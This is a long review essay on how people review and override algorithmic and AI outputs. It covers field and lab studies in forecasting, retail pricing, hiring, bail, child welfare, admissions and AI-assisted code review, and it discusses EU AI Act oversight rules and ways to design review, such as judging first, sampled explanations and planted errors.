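Karelaia and Hogarth's review suggests that information about the task may help more than attention to one's own reasoning. They compared experiments in which people learned over many trials and received different kinds of feedback. Information about how the cues relate to the criterion was associated with larger improvements, but information about people's own weights was not, and neither was learning the outcomes alone. The experiments also differed in other ways, although the researchers controlled for several of them. An officer who must explain her decisions learns, at best, something about her own weights, and she would still need to see the relevant cases or be told in order to learn that two features clash.

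### Whether auditors combine cues

Experts are less likely to make an additive mistake if people in their field already think in terms of combinations. Auditors are a good group to study because the controls in a company's accounts often substitute for each other. For example, having the same clerk approve and record payments matters a great deal if nobody checks them, but less if a manager independently checks every one.

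Early research on auditors mostly found that additive rules described their judgements well and that interactions between cues explained little of the variation. Brown and Solomon (1991), in *Configural Information Processing in Auditing*, argued that researchers should look for interactions where knowledge of auditing gives a reason to expect them. They found that many auditors combined the cues as expected in tasks designed this way. These results are better evidence about expertise than an average over tasks that may not have required configural thinking.

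The early results are also open to doubt for a statistical reason. Suppose a judge always multiplies two cues, each of which can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, as in the task of Seitz and colleagues. An additive rule still explains 91 per cent of the variation in her answers over the sixteen possible cases, and the interaction explains only 9 per cent. A researcher could easily conclude from these percentages that she mostly adds. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* makes a related criticism of the regression version of the lens model, that researchers came to study how accurate people are instead of how they reach their judgements.

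If an additive rule captures 91 per cent of what an auditor does, replacing her with that rule loses little on average. But the loss falls mainly on unusual combinations, and a reviewer's job is largely to deal with those.

### Noticing an unusual combination

Many organisations hope that reviewers will spot a model's mistakes more easily if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with models that predicted New York apartment prices. The models used two or eight features, and participants saw either how the model weighted them or only its prediction. The predictions themselves were the same, so any difference between groups had to come from what people could see.

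People who saw a simple model's weights were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information probably overwhelmed them.

One of the apartments the model overpriced had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. An additive model gives every bathroom the same value, although the third is probably worth very little to someone who lives alone. This suggests another explanation for the result. Someone who checks the model line by line will find sensible weights for bathrooms and floor area. The mistake lies in the combination, which is easier to notice by looking at the apartment. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, and both explanations may well be partly right.

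If it is right, showing reviewers an additive model's weights could have the same drawback as asking them to explain their own judgement cue by cue, because both direct attention to one feature at a time.

### Adding facts the model lacks

A reviewer with private information has to decide how far to move away from the model in each case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied people who predicted product demand with an algorithm's help and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Participants tended to average their own prediction and the algorithm's using the same weights every time, so they stayed too close to the algorithm when their information was valuable and moved too far from it when they had none.

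Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran an online forecasting game in which 69 people made a forecast, saw recommendations and then gave a final answer. When two AI systems advised them, participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. This is an average over rounds, so it doesn't show whether individuals changed their weights from case to case.

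Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for what only they know, instead of asking them for a full forecast. They show mathematically that this should be more accurate, because people who make a full forecast also make random errors in using the information the algorithm already has. The advantage disappears if people are perfectly consistent, and it shrinks as people get worse at judging their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

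Suppose a model estimates the default risk of 100 loan applicants and is exactly right for 80 of them. For each of the other 20, the loan officer knows a fact that the model lacks. This fact puts the true risk 20 percentage points above the model's estimate for 10 applicants and 20 points below it for the other 10. When the officer forecasts an applicant's whole risk herself, she is typically off by 10 points in a random direction, but when she estimates only the effect of the missing fact, she is typically off by 5.

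| Method | Error without a private fact | Error with a private fact | Error over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 20 | 8.9 |
| Officer's full forecast | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One third officer, two thirds model | 3.3 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| Model plus the officer's adjustment | 0 | 5 | 2.2 |

The fixed average does better than either the officer or the model alone, but it makes the 80 good forecasts worse and uses only a third of what she knows about the other 20 applicants. The adjustment works well here partly because she leaves the 80 alone. If she also changed each of those by about 5 points at random, the overall error would be 5. This is a realistic worry because Sele and Chugunova's participants changed most of the estimates they saw.

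Balakrishnan and her co-authors also found that people did better when they knew which features the algorithm used, even if they couldn't see how it used them. This is consistent with the apartment experiment because the reviewers had different problems to solve. A list of inputs helps a reviewer work out which of the facts she knows are missing from the model. In the apartment experiment, reviewers needed to recognize unusual combinations of features, and seeing the model's weights gave them more to read without helping them do that.

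The adjustment is harder when the effect of the missing fact depends on the other facts. In an elemental task, a promotion lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, so an officer who has learned that amount can apply it to every file. In a configural task, a promotion may matter a great deal for an applicant with heavy debts and hardly at all for one with large savings. The officer then has to read the rest of the file to decide how much to adjust, and the model already has some of the information she needs. Her adjustments will probably contain more error, which reduces the advantage of asking for an adjustment, according to Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis. Asking for one could still be better than using a fixed average, since she would decide case by case whether to change the model's estimate at all.

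## What happens when human review is part of a working system?

Demand planners in many companies routinely adjust a model's forecasts to account for facts the model lacks, such as a coming promotion. Researchers have used company records to check whether these adjustments help, and have done similar studies of retail managers, judges, admissions officers and software engineers. None of these studies compared process with outcome accountability, but their evidence comes from people doing their ordinary jobs and often shows what the reviewers knew, what they were accountable for and what counted as success.

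### Adjusting demand forecasts

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where planners could change the software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and downward adjustments were more likely to help than upward ones.

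An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes how the planners worked. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. The software extrapolated from past sales. Forecasting, marketing, sales and production staff, who also knew about promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and customers' plans, then met to agree a final figure.

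The forecasters said that accuracy was one of their aims and that senior managers left their figures alone. It is less clear whether anyone evaluated them on accuracy. Fildes and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies measured forecasters' performance poorly. They also cite a study of a multinational in which 92 per cent of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

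Forecasts were judged by how close they came to actual sales. This is a good test because a company learns its sales whatever it had forecast, although sales can understate demand when a product is out of stock. The software's original forecast is also on record, so researchers can compare every adjusted forecast with the original. The table shows how often planners adjusted in the right direction, meaning that sales were above the software's forecast when they raised it or below it when they lowered it. Small adjustments are those below the median size for that company and direction.

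| Adjustment | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

The retailer's small upward adjustments were right less than half the time. Even an adjustment in the right direction makes the forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as it should be. At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the median error from 21 to 43 per cent of actual sales, while downward ones reduced it from 25 to 21 per cent. At the manufacturers, adjustments in both directions reduced the median error. But upward adjustments raised the average error from 29 to 40 per cent, so a minority of them must have been far off.

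Errors measured as a percentage of sales make upward adjustments look somewhat worse than they are. A forecast of 200 for a product that sells 100 has an error of 100 per cent, while a forecast of 100 for a product that sells 200 has an error of 50 per cent. But this way of measuring error can't explain why so many upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, which was probably due to optimism. Fildes and colleagues also considered whether planners had expected a real increase too early. In that case their next adjustment should usually have been right, but at the manufacturers 43 per cent of upward adjustments that followed a wrong one were wrong too.

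The manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts. Planners are unlikely to have had special news about that many products every month, so they probably made many of the small changes to try to improve on the software without new information. In the laboratory, reviewers who had only the model's information also made many changes that did not help.

These forecasts date from 2003 to 2005 and were made with simple software. Planners would have less to add to a current model that already includes promotions and weather. So the evidence that large, well-informed adjustments help may be more dated than the evidence that small ones do harm.

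### Overrides in retail

Later field experiments in retail compared profits when managers could and could not override the software. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. However, the merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature and declining ones. This is likely because a tool has little history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

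*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers. An algorithm sets each product's discount in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, can lower the price further. The company ultimately wants them to maximise profit, but the researchers think other considerations, including distrust of the algorithm, may also influence them.

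Pricing managers then have to approve the new discounts, in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's limits, so their approval does not protect against a bad price for a particular product.

In the first experiment, the researchers selected overrides that the company itself predicted would be poor, covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked some of them at random. Blocking them increased profits, and the gain was largest for the overrides predicted to be worst. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and included overrides of any predicted quality. Blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Managers' overrides that were predicted to be good increased profit, but their bad overrides cancelled out much of the benefit.

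Part of the harm may come from how the company organises the work. Managers have to propose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm can set a different one for each. A manager who is right about German customers could therefore lose money in Italy without having misjudged the product.

Average profit may also understate the value of keeping people involved, because they might prevent rare, expensive mistakes. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall an automated pricing failure that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Preventing one such mistake could make up for many slightly harmful overrides, but an experiment during ordinary trading is unlikely to include such a mistake. Zalando also automatically limits how far a price can move in a week, which leaves fewer extreme pricing errors for people to prevent.

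### Hiring against a test score

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw whether each applicant scored in the top, middle or bottom group. The firms encouraged managers to use the scores but let them decide whom to hire, because they might know something useful that the test had missed.

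*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study that judged hiring by how long new employees stayed in the job. Testing applicants increased the average stay by about 15 per cent. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone from a lower-scoring group although a better-scoring applicant was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions mainly because they knew better than the test, those hires should have stayed longer.

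The managers' main duty, however, was to fill vacancies. A manager who needs staff by Monday has a good reason to take an applicant who can start at once, even if another would probably stay longer. The researchers tested whether managers had accepted shorter job tenure to get workers who were better in other ways, and found this unlikely. But the researchers didn't assign exceptions at random. A manager at an unpleasant workplace may have more urgent vacancies and also lose more workers, so the link between exceptions and short tenure may exaggerate how bad the exceptions were.

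### Outcomes that nobody sees

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with one another partly because nobody can know how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Research on bail has the same problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who made bail decisions with an algorithm's help. According to Huelden and colleagues' summary of the study, judges may override the algorithm to use private knowledge, but may also bring back human mistakes and biases. To find out which happens more often, researchers need to know how defendants would behave if released, and they can observe this only for defendants the judge released.

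Suppose that 200 defendants have the same risk score and that 20 per cent of them would commit a crime if released. The judge learns things in court that aren't in the algorithm's data. She releases 100 people, of whom 10 per cent go on to commit a crime, and detains the other 100, of whom 30 per cent would have done so. A researcher sees only the 10 crimes among those released. If he assumes that people with the same score carry the same risk, he will conclude that only 10 of the detained defendants would have committed a crime, when the true number is 30, and that the judge detained people no more dangerous than those she released. This assumption rules out the possibility that she had useful private information, which is what he set out to test.

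The gap can also make a reviewer look better than she is. Suppose another judge has no private information and picks 100 of the 200 defendants at random to release. About 20 of them will commit a crime. If she released only 50, about 10 would. Nobody would see the additional people she had detained for no reason. A court that held her accountable for crimes by released defendants would reward her for detaining more people. Likewise, a loan officer who answers only for defaults can improve her record by rejecting good borrowers.

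Researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes if a court assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose that, of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 13 commit a crime, and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 7 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, then 6 of the 20 people whom only the strict judge would detain commit a crime when released, a rate of 30 per cent. Researchers still learn nothing about the 10 whom both judges would detain.

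Researchers can also randomise whether the judge sees the algorithm's output. Imai and colleagues (2023) evaluated such an experiment with a pretrial risk assessment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour. Such an experiment can show whether an algorithm changes results, but it still can't show which individual detentions were unnecessary.

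Even complete information about outcomes wouldn't settle whether an override was wrong. Lee and colleagues also describe research by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. These judges may have believed the scores and still thought a young person deserved a shorter sentence. In Kentucky, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Measuring predictive accuracy alone would not distinguish leniency towards young defendants from racial discrimination.

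### Faulty scores in child welfare

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) could study an algorithm's mistakes more directly because some of the scores that child-welfare hotline workers saw misestimated risk. Lee and colleagues report that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is some of the most encouraging field evidence about reviewers. The workers heard what callers reported about a family, a source of information that participants in most laboratory experiments lacked. This may have helped them notice when a score didn't fit. Needing approval made an override more burdensome, as in the earlier calculation about justifying overrides, but the workers still responded to the errors. Success here meant departing from a faulty score, whether or not the child had a better outcome. Workers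 could also be less likely to follow faulty scores and still follow many of them.

Later research on call screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also favours the reviewers. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, while the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. This gap doesn't show whether the workers chose the right families.

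### Scores in college admissions

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions decisions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. This design avoided deliberately showing some applicants' scores as worse than they were, which would have been unethical.

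The admissions officers knew the university's priorities and had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which the models lacked. They were responsible for the final decisions, and the university used the scores only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Because the officers had to build a class that met several competing goals, there was no correct answer to compare their decisions with. Lee and colleagues therefore measured only whether the score changed the decision.

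Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score increased the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points on average, which could easily be due to chance. The effect didn't grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened, and there was no clear effect among applicants with a very high score from at least one model.

But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so a small difference in percentage points could still matter. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of a luckier score runs from a loss of about 0.2 percentage points to a gain of about 1.1. At the upper end, a luckier score would increase an applicant's chance of getting in by about a quarter. The experiment rules out that officers follow the score mechanically, but not that it influences them modestly.

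It also can't show whether the officers weighed the scores sensibly or ignored them. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but that would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models had learned to predict the university's own decisions. Officers who ignore a score prevent its errors from affecting applicants, but also lose any useful information it contains.

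### Reviewing twice as much code

Reviewers who can correct a model may still fail to do so if they have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. Output meant the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the shared version.

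The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 to 44 pull requests a month. The number of contributors also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The table shows how the company handled the extra work.

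| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment leaves no evidence that anyone read the code, although a careful reader may have found nothing to criticise.

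He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. These figures do not show that the company lost nothing by reviewing less.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because merging is partly the reviewers' own decision. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious defect, and reviewers reject 60 of those and merge everything else. The merge rate is 94 per cent, and 40 defective pull requests are merged. If the number of defective pull requests later doubles to 200 and reviewers still reject only 60, the merge rate stays at 94 per cent even though the code is worse. Reviewers now catch 30 per cent of the defective pull requests instead of 60 per cent, and merge the other 140.

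Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If human review had been stopping many mistakes that quickly break the software, and nothing had replaced it, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues reasonably take their absence as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Reverts also miss defects that are discovered much later, and code that works but is hard to maintain.

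The evidence on bug fixes is less reassuring. At the level of AI use in April 2026, there were an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer as there would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Bug fixes were more common in the week after developers merged AI-written code, but so was work on new features, by almost the same amount, which suggests that these developers were busier in general. The changes that the company labeled as AI-written may also have been safer ones, so this is only weak evidence that the code was sound.

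The company's engineers answered for a target that counted merged changes, which didn't reward reviewers for spending an hour on someone else's code. He and colleagues didn't measure what knowledge reviewers had that the AI tools lacked, such as why an older part of the code works as it does, so the data can't show how much knowledge went unused. The data also come from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

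Automated review doesn't seem to have solved the workload problem elsewhere. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. Some also worried about over-reliance. The company StrongDM has gone further and instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

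### How reviewers change with repeated use

Most field studies report an average effect over some period, but people may treat a model differently after six months than on the first day. In the Virginia research, judges used the risk scores less over time. Other reviewers may gradually check less because a model is usually right, or learn from experience when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with changes of this kind.

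They define four effects, each of which compares reviewers at the same date who have had different access to the model. Suppose that groups of equally able loan officers make the following shares of correct decisions:

| Access to the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time today | 78% |
| For six months, including today | 74% |
| For six months, but not today | 66% |

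The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the model for the first time, which here is 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes to people who have the model today, or 74 − 78 = −4 points. Together they make up the global effect, the difference between always and never having the model:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 8 − 4 = 4 points

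The skilling effect is the difference in performance between officers who have just lost the model and those who never had it. Here it is 66 − 70 = −4 points, so the officers have become worse at working alone. A one-day trial would show a gain of 8 points, but not the smaller long-term benefit or the loss of skill.

Longer trials can also mislead if officers see the model's output for some cases but not others. An officer who gets used to the model may read the remaining files less carefully. Her unaided decisions then get worse, which makes the model look more helpful than it is. In the bail experiment, the judge saw the assessment in only some cases. Imai and colleagues found no sign that earlier cases affected later ones, but according to Wang and Baiocchi, they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

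Wang and Baiocchi propose that some reviewers always have the model, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it on different dates. This design would let researchers estimate all four effects. No such comparison was possible for reviewers at the software company, because their workload doubled while they were getting used to AI-written code. Their growing share of silent approvals could reflect habit, lack of time or both.

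The four definitions also assume that the model stays the same throughout the trial. During the months that He and colleagues studied, three new AI models came out, and programmers regarded two of them as major advances. A reviewer who had learned which mistakes to expect from one model may have had to learn them again for the next.

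## How should review and sign-off be arranged?

An organisation that has people review a model must decide when reviewers see the model's output, what they have to write down and how to evaluate them. European law settles little of this. It specifies in some detail the conditions reviewers should work under, but not how many of a model's errors they should catch.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended, requires the companies that build these systems to make it possible for people to oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features,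 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design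 could therefore avoid having to comply with Article 14 for years.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, its Article 22 generally bans decisions that a machine makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. The ban covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The European Commission has proposed loosening this rule, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise in the Council of member states appears to have dropped the change.

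A bank can avoid the ban by having a loan officer make the decision, but she might approve everything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, addressed this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper argues that a process is in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The paper does not offer a legal interpretation.

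| Source | What it asks for | Process or result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewers can understand, question, override and stop the system | Process |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise harm | Result, but with no measure |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people separately confirm a remote identification | Process |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Reviewers have competence, training, authority and support | Process |
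| GDPR, Article 22 | A machine does not decide alone, outside the exceptions | Process |
| EDPS paper (not binding) | Review improves decisions and prevents harm | Result |

A bank could meet most of these requirements without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors. The AI Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The 2026 amendments moved it further towards process by requiring only that organisations take measures to support this knowledge.

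Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), add that the Act's focus on the companies that build systems doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, the builder can add an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but the bank using the system decides how many files an officer must clear in an hour.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

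Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms by giving a false sense of security. A government agency can answer any complaint about its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the official takes the blame if something goes wrong.

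Suppose a bank is considering a model that wrongly decides 200 of 1,000 applications. It would normally reject such a model, but it accepts this one because it expects its reviewers to catch 150 of the errors, leaving 50. In practice they catch 60 and also reverse 24 correct decisions, so 164 applications are wrongly decided. A model that made 100 errors without any review would have served applicants better. Review did reduce the errors from 200 to 164, but applicants were harmed because the bank chose the model on the assumption that review would leave only 50.

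Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply to Green is that the AI Act does not treat oversight as a substitute for a good system. Article 14 applies alongside other requirements, and refers in particular to risks that remain after a company has met them. That answers Green on how the law is written, but an organisation under pressure to save money may still rely on its reviewers to make up for a poor system. The EDPS largely agrees with Green. It wants oversight to complement testing and public approval before use, and it wants some systems, such as those that claim to recognise job applicants' emotions, to be rejected outright.

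Laux (2023) would keep human oversight but design it for reviewers who will sometimes be biased or careless. His proposals include rotating overseers, having several people share a decision, publishing tests of how well oversight works and letting people challenge it in court. He acknowledges that these measures can't guarantee safe systems. His plan overlaps a good deal with Green's, since both would require organisations to collect evidence about their reviewers.

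Green's claim about what people can do is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. The child-welfare workers and the accountable students in the flight simulations did better than it suggests, and both groups had other information to check the system against. Green's argument is most convincing where reviewers lack such information, because they then have no means of providing the check that the review requirement is meant to ensure.

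### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's

The usual advice for reducing automation bias is to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the system's. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent, and cites a 2023 study of the bias in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when a suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

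In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-ray images. They compared showing an AI system's findings from the start with showing them only after the radiologist had recorded a provisional answer. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer to complete the task.

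Judging first may therefore make people stick to their own answers more without making them better at spotting the model's errors. Whether that helps depends on who is usually right. Suppose an officer and a model disagree on 30 of 100 applications, and exactly one of them is right each time. She switches to the model's answer 60 per cent of the time when it is right, and keeps her own answer 70 per cent of the time when she is right. Judging first changes these figures to 50 and 80 per cent.

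| Who is right in the 30 disagreements | Right answers, model shown first | Right answers, officer judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Model in 20, officer in 10 | 19 | 18 |
| Model in 10, officer in 20 | 20 | 21 |

With the stronger model, the bank loses one correct decision by having the officer judge first. With the weaker model, it gains one.

A larger experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), had more encouraging results. The researchers asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce a meal's carbohydrates. They tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI suggestion: asking for an answer first, making people wait for the suggestion, and showing it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance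 most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, whereas in the phone experiments, having to explain oneself mainly helped people who were less fond of analytical thinking.

Whether or not recording an officer's first answer improves accuracy, it lets the bank measure how she uses the model. Recording it for a random tenth of her files might be enough.

### Reasons for overrides, approvals or both

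Most organisations that ask reviewers for reasons do so only when they override the model. This makes it safer for reviewers to accept outputs that are probably wrong, as the earlier calculation of the override threshold showed. Asking for reasons for approvals too removes this distortion but takes far more time. If an officer approves 95 outputs and overrides 5, and each explanation takes five minutes, explaining every decision takes more than eight hours, compared with 25 minutes for the overrides alone.

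The bank could reduce the work by drawing files at random. It could ask for a written explanation of one decision in ten, whether an approval or an override, and tell the officer only after she has decided. She would then expect the same effort whichever way she decides, so the distortion would disappear with a tenth as many explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar lottery with their invented bugs. It didn't improve people's judgement, but the participants had no model output to check and no further evidence to look up.

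Researchers don't appear to have compared the three versions directly among people reviewing a model. The field evidence mostly concerns how easily reviewers can override a model. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much support unemployed people would get, and advisers could change its classification. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors. Requiring balanced reasons on a form would have made little difference there, because the pressure came from the advisers' managers.

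A form with a line for each cue may encourage additive reasoning, which is a problem in configural tasks. A better form might ask which documents the reviewer checked and which facts she knows that are missing from the model's inputs. An evaluator can verify both answers, but it is much harder to establish whether a general account of her reasoning is true, as the bug experiments showed.

### Explanations of the model's output

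Explanations should help a reviewer notice when the model is wrong, but they can make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's recommendation and could then change it, but received no feedback. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with an explanation of how the car's features had affected it. The model was originally 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

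On average, participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a correct recommendation 0.6 times. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones than people who didn't, a net loss of about 0.2 correct answers in 12. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, so the experiment doesn't directly show that explanations lower performance.

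The researchers base their argument on a statistical model of how explanations might lead to harmful switches. Explanations made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. When the model held these beliefs constant, people who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

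| Link between perceived transparency and harmful switches | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through belief in the system's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the system responsible | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

This account of how explanations could do harm is plausible, but the researchers randomised only the explanations. They asked about transparency, competence and responsibility after the 12 cars, so people who had often followed the model may have called it competent to justify having done so. Perceived transparency was also linked about as strongly to helpful switches as to harmful ones (0.17 for both). Because the model did no better than chance, following it more could hardly improve people's results. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, following it more might improve them.

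Other experiments on explanations have had mixed results. The undated essay *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* cites two experiments from 2023 in which explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. The EDPS cites other research from 2023 that found explanations can reduce over-reliance, and that people valued them most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and money was at stake.

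These results may differ because explanations vary in how much they help people check an answer. If a loan model's explanation lists the applicant's income as 4,000 euros a month and the payslip shows 2,500, the officer can see the error. If the explanation includes only the fact that income raised the score, she learns that the model used a sensible cue, which is a reason to trust the model but doesn't help her check its answer. A bank should probably choose explanations that officers can check against the applicant's file.

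Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including having people make their own judgment first, reminding them that the decision is theirs, and making them justify switching to the model's answer. They didn't test any of these, and requiring a justification could encourage people to reject good outputs.

### Planted errors and random audits

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. As a model improves, its remaining errors may therefore become harder to catch.

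Reviewers who rarely see errors can be tested with planted ones. Airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows the screener whether she found them. A bank could do the same with fictional applications in which the model's output contradicts a document. If an officer reviews 50 files a day and the model is wrong in 2 per cent of them, she sees one error a day. Adding three planted files would raise that to four errors in 53 files, or about 8 per cent.

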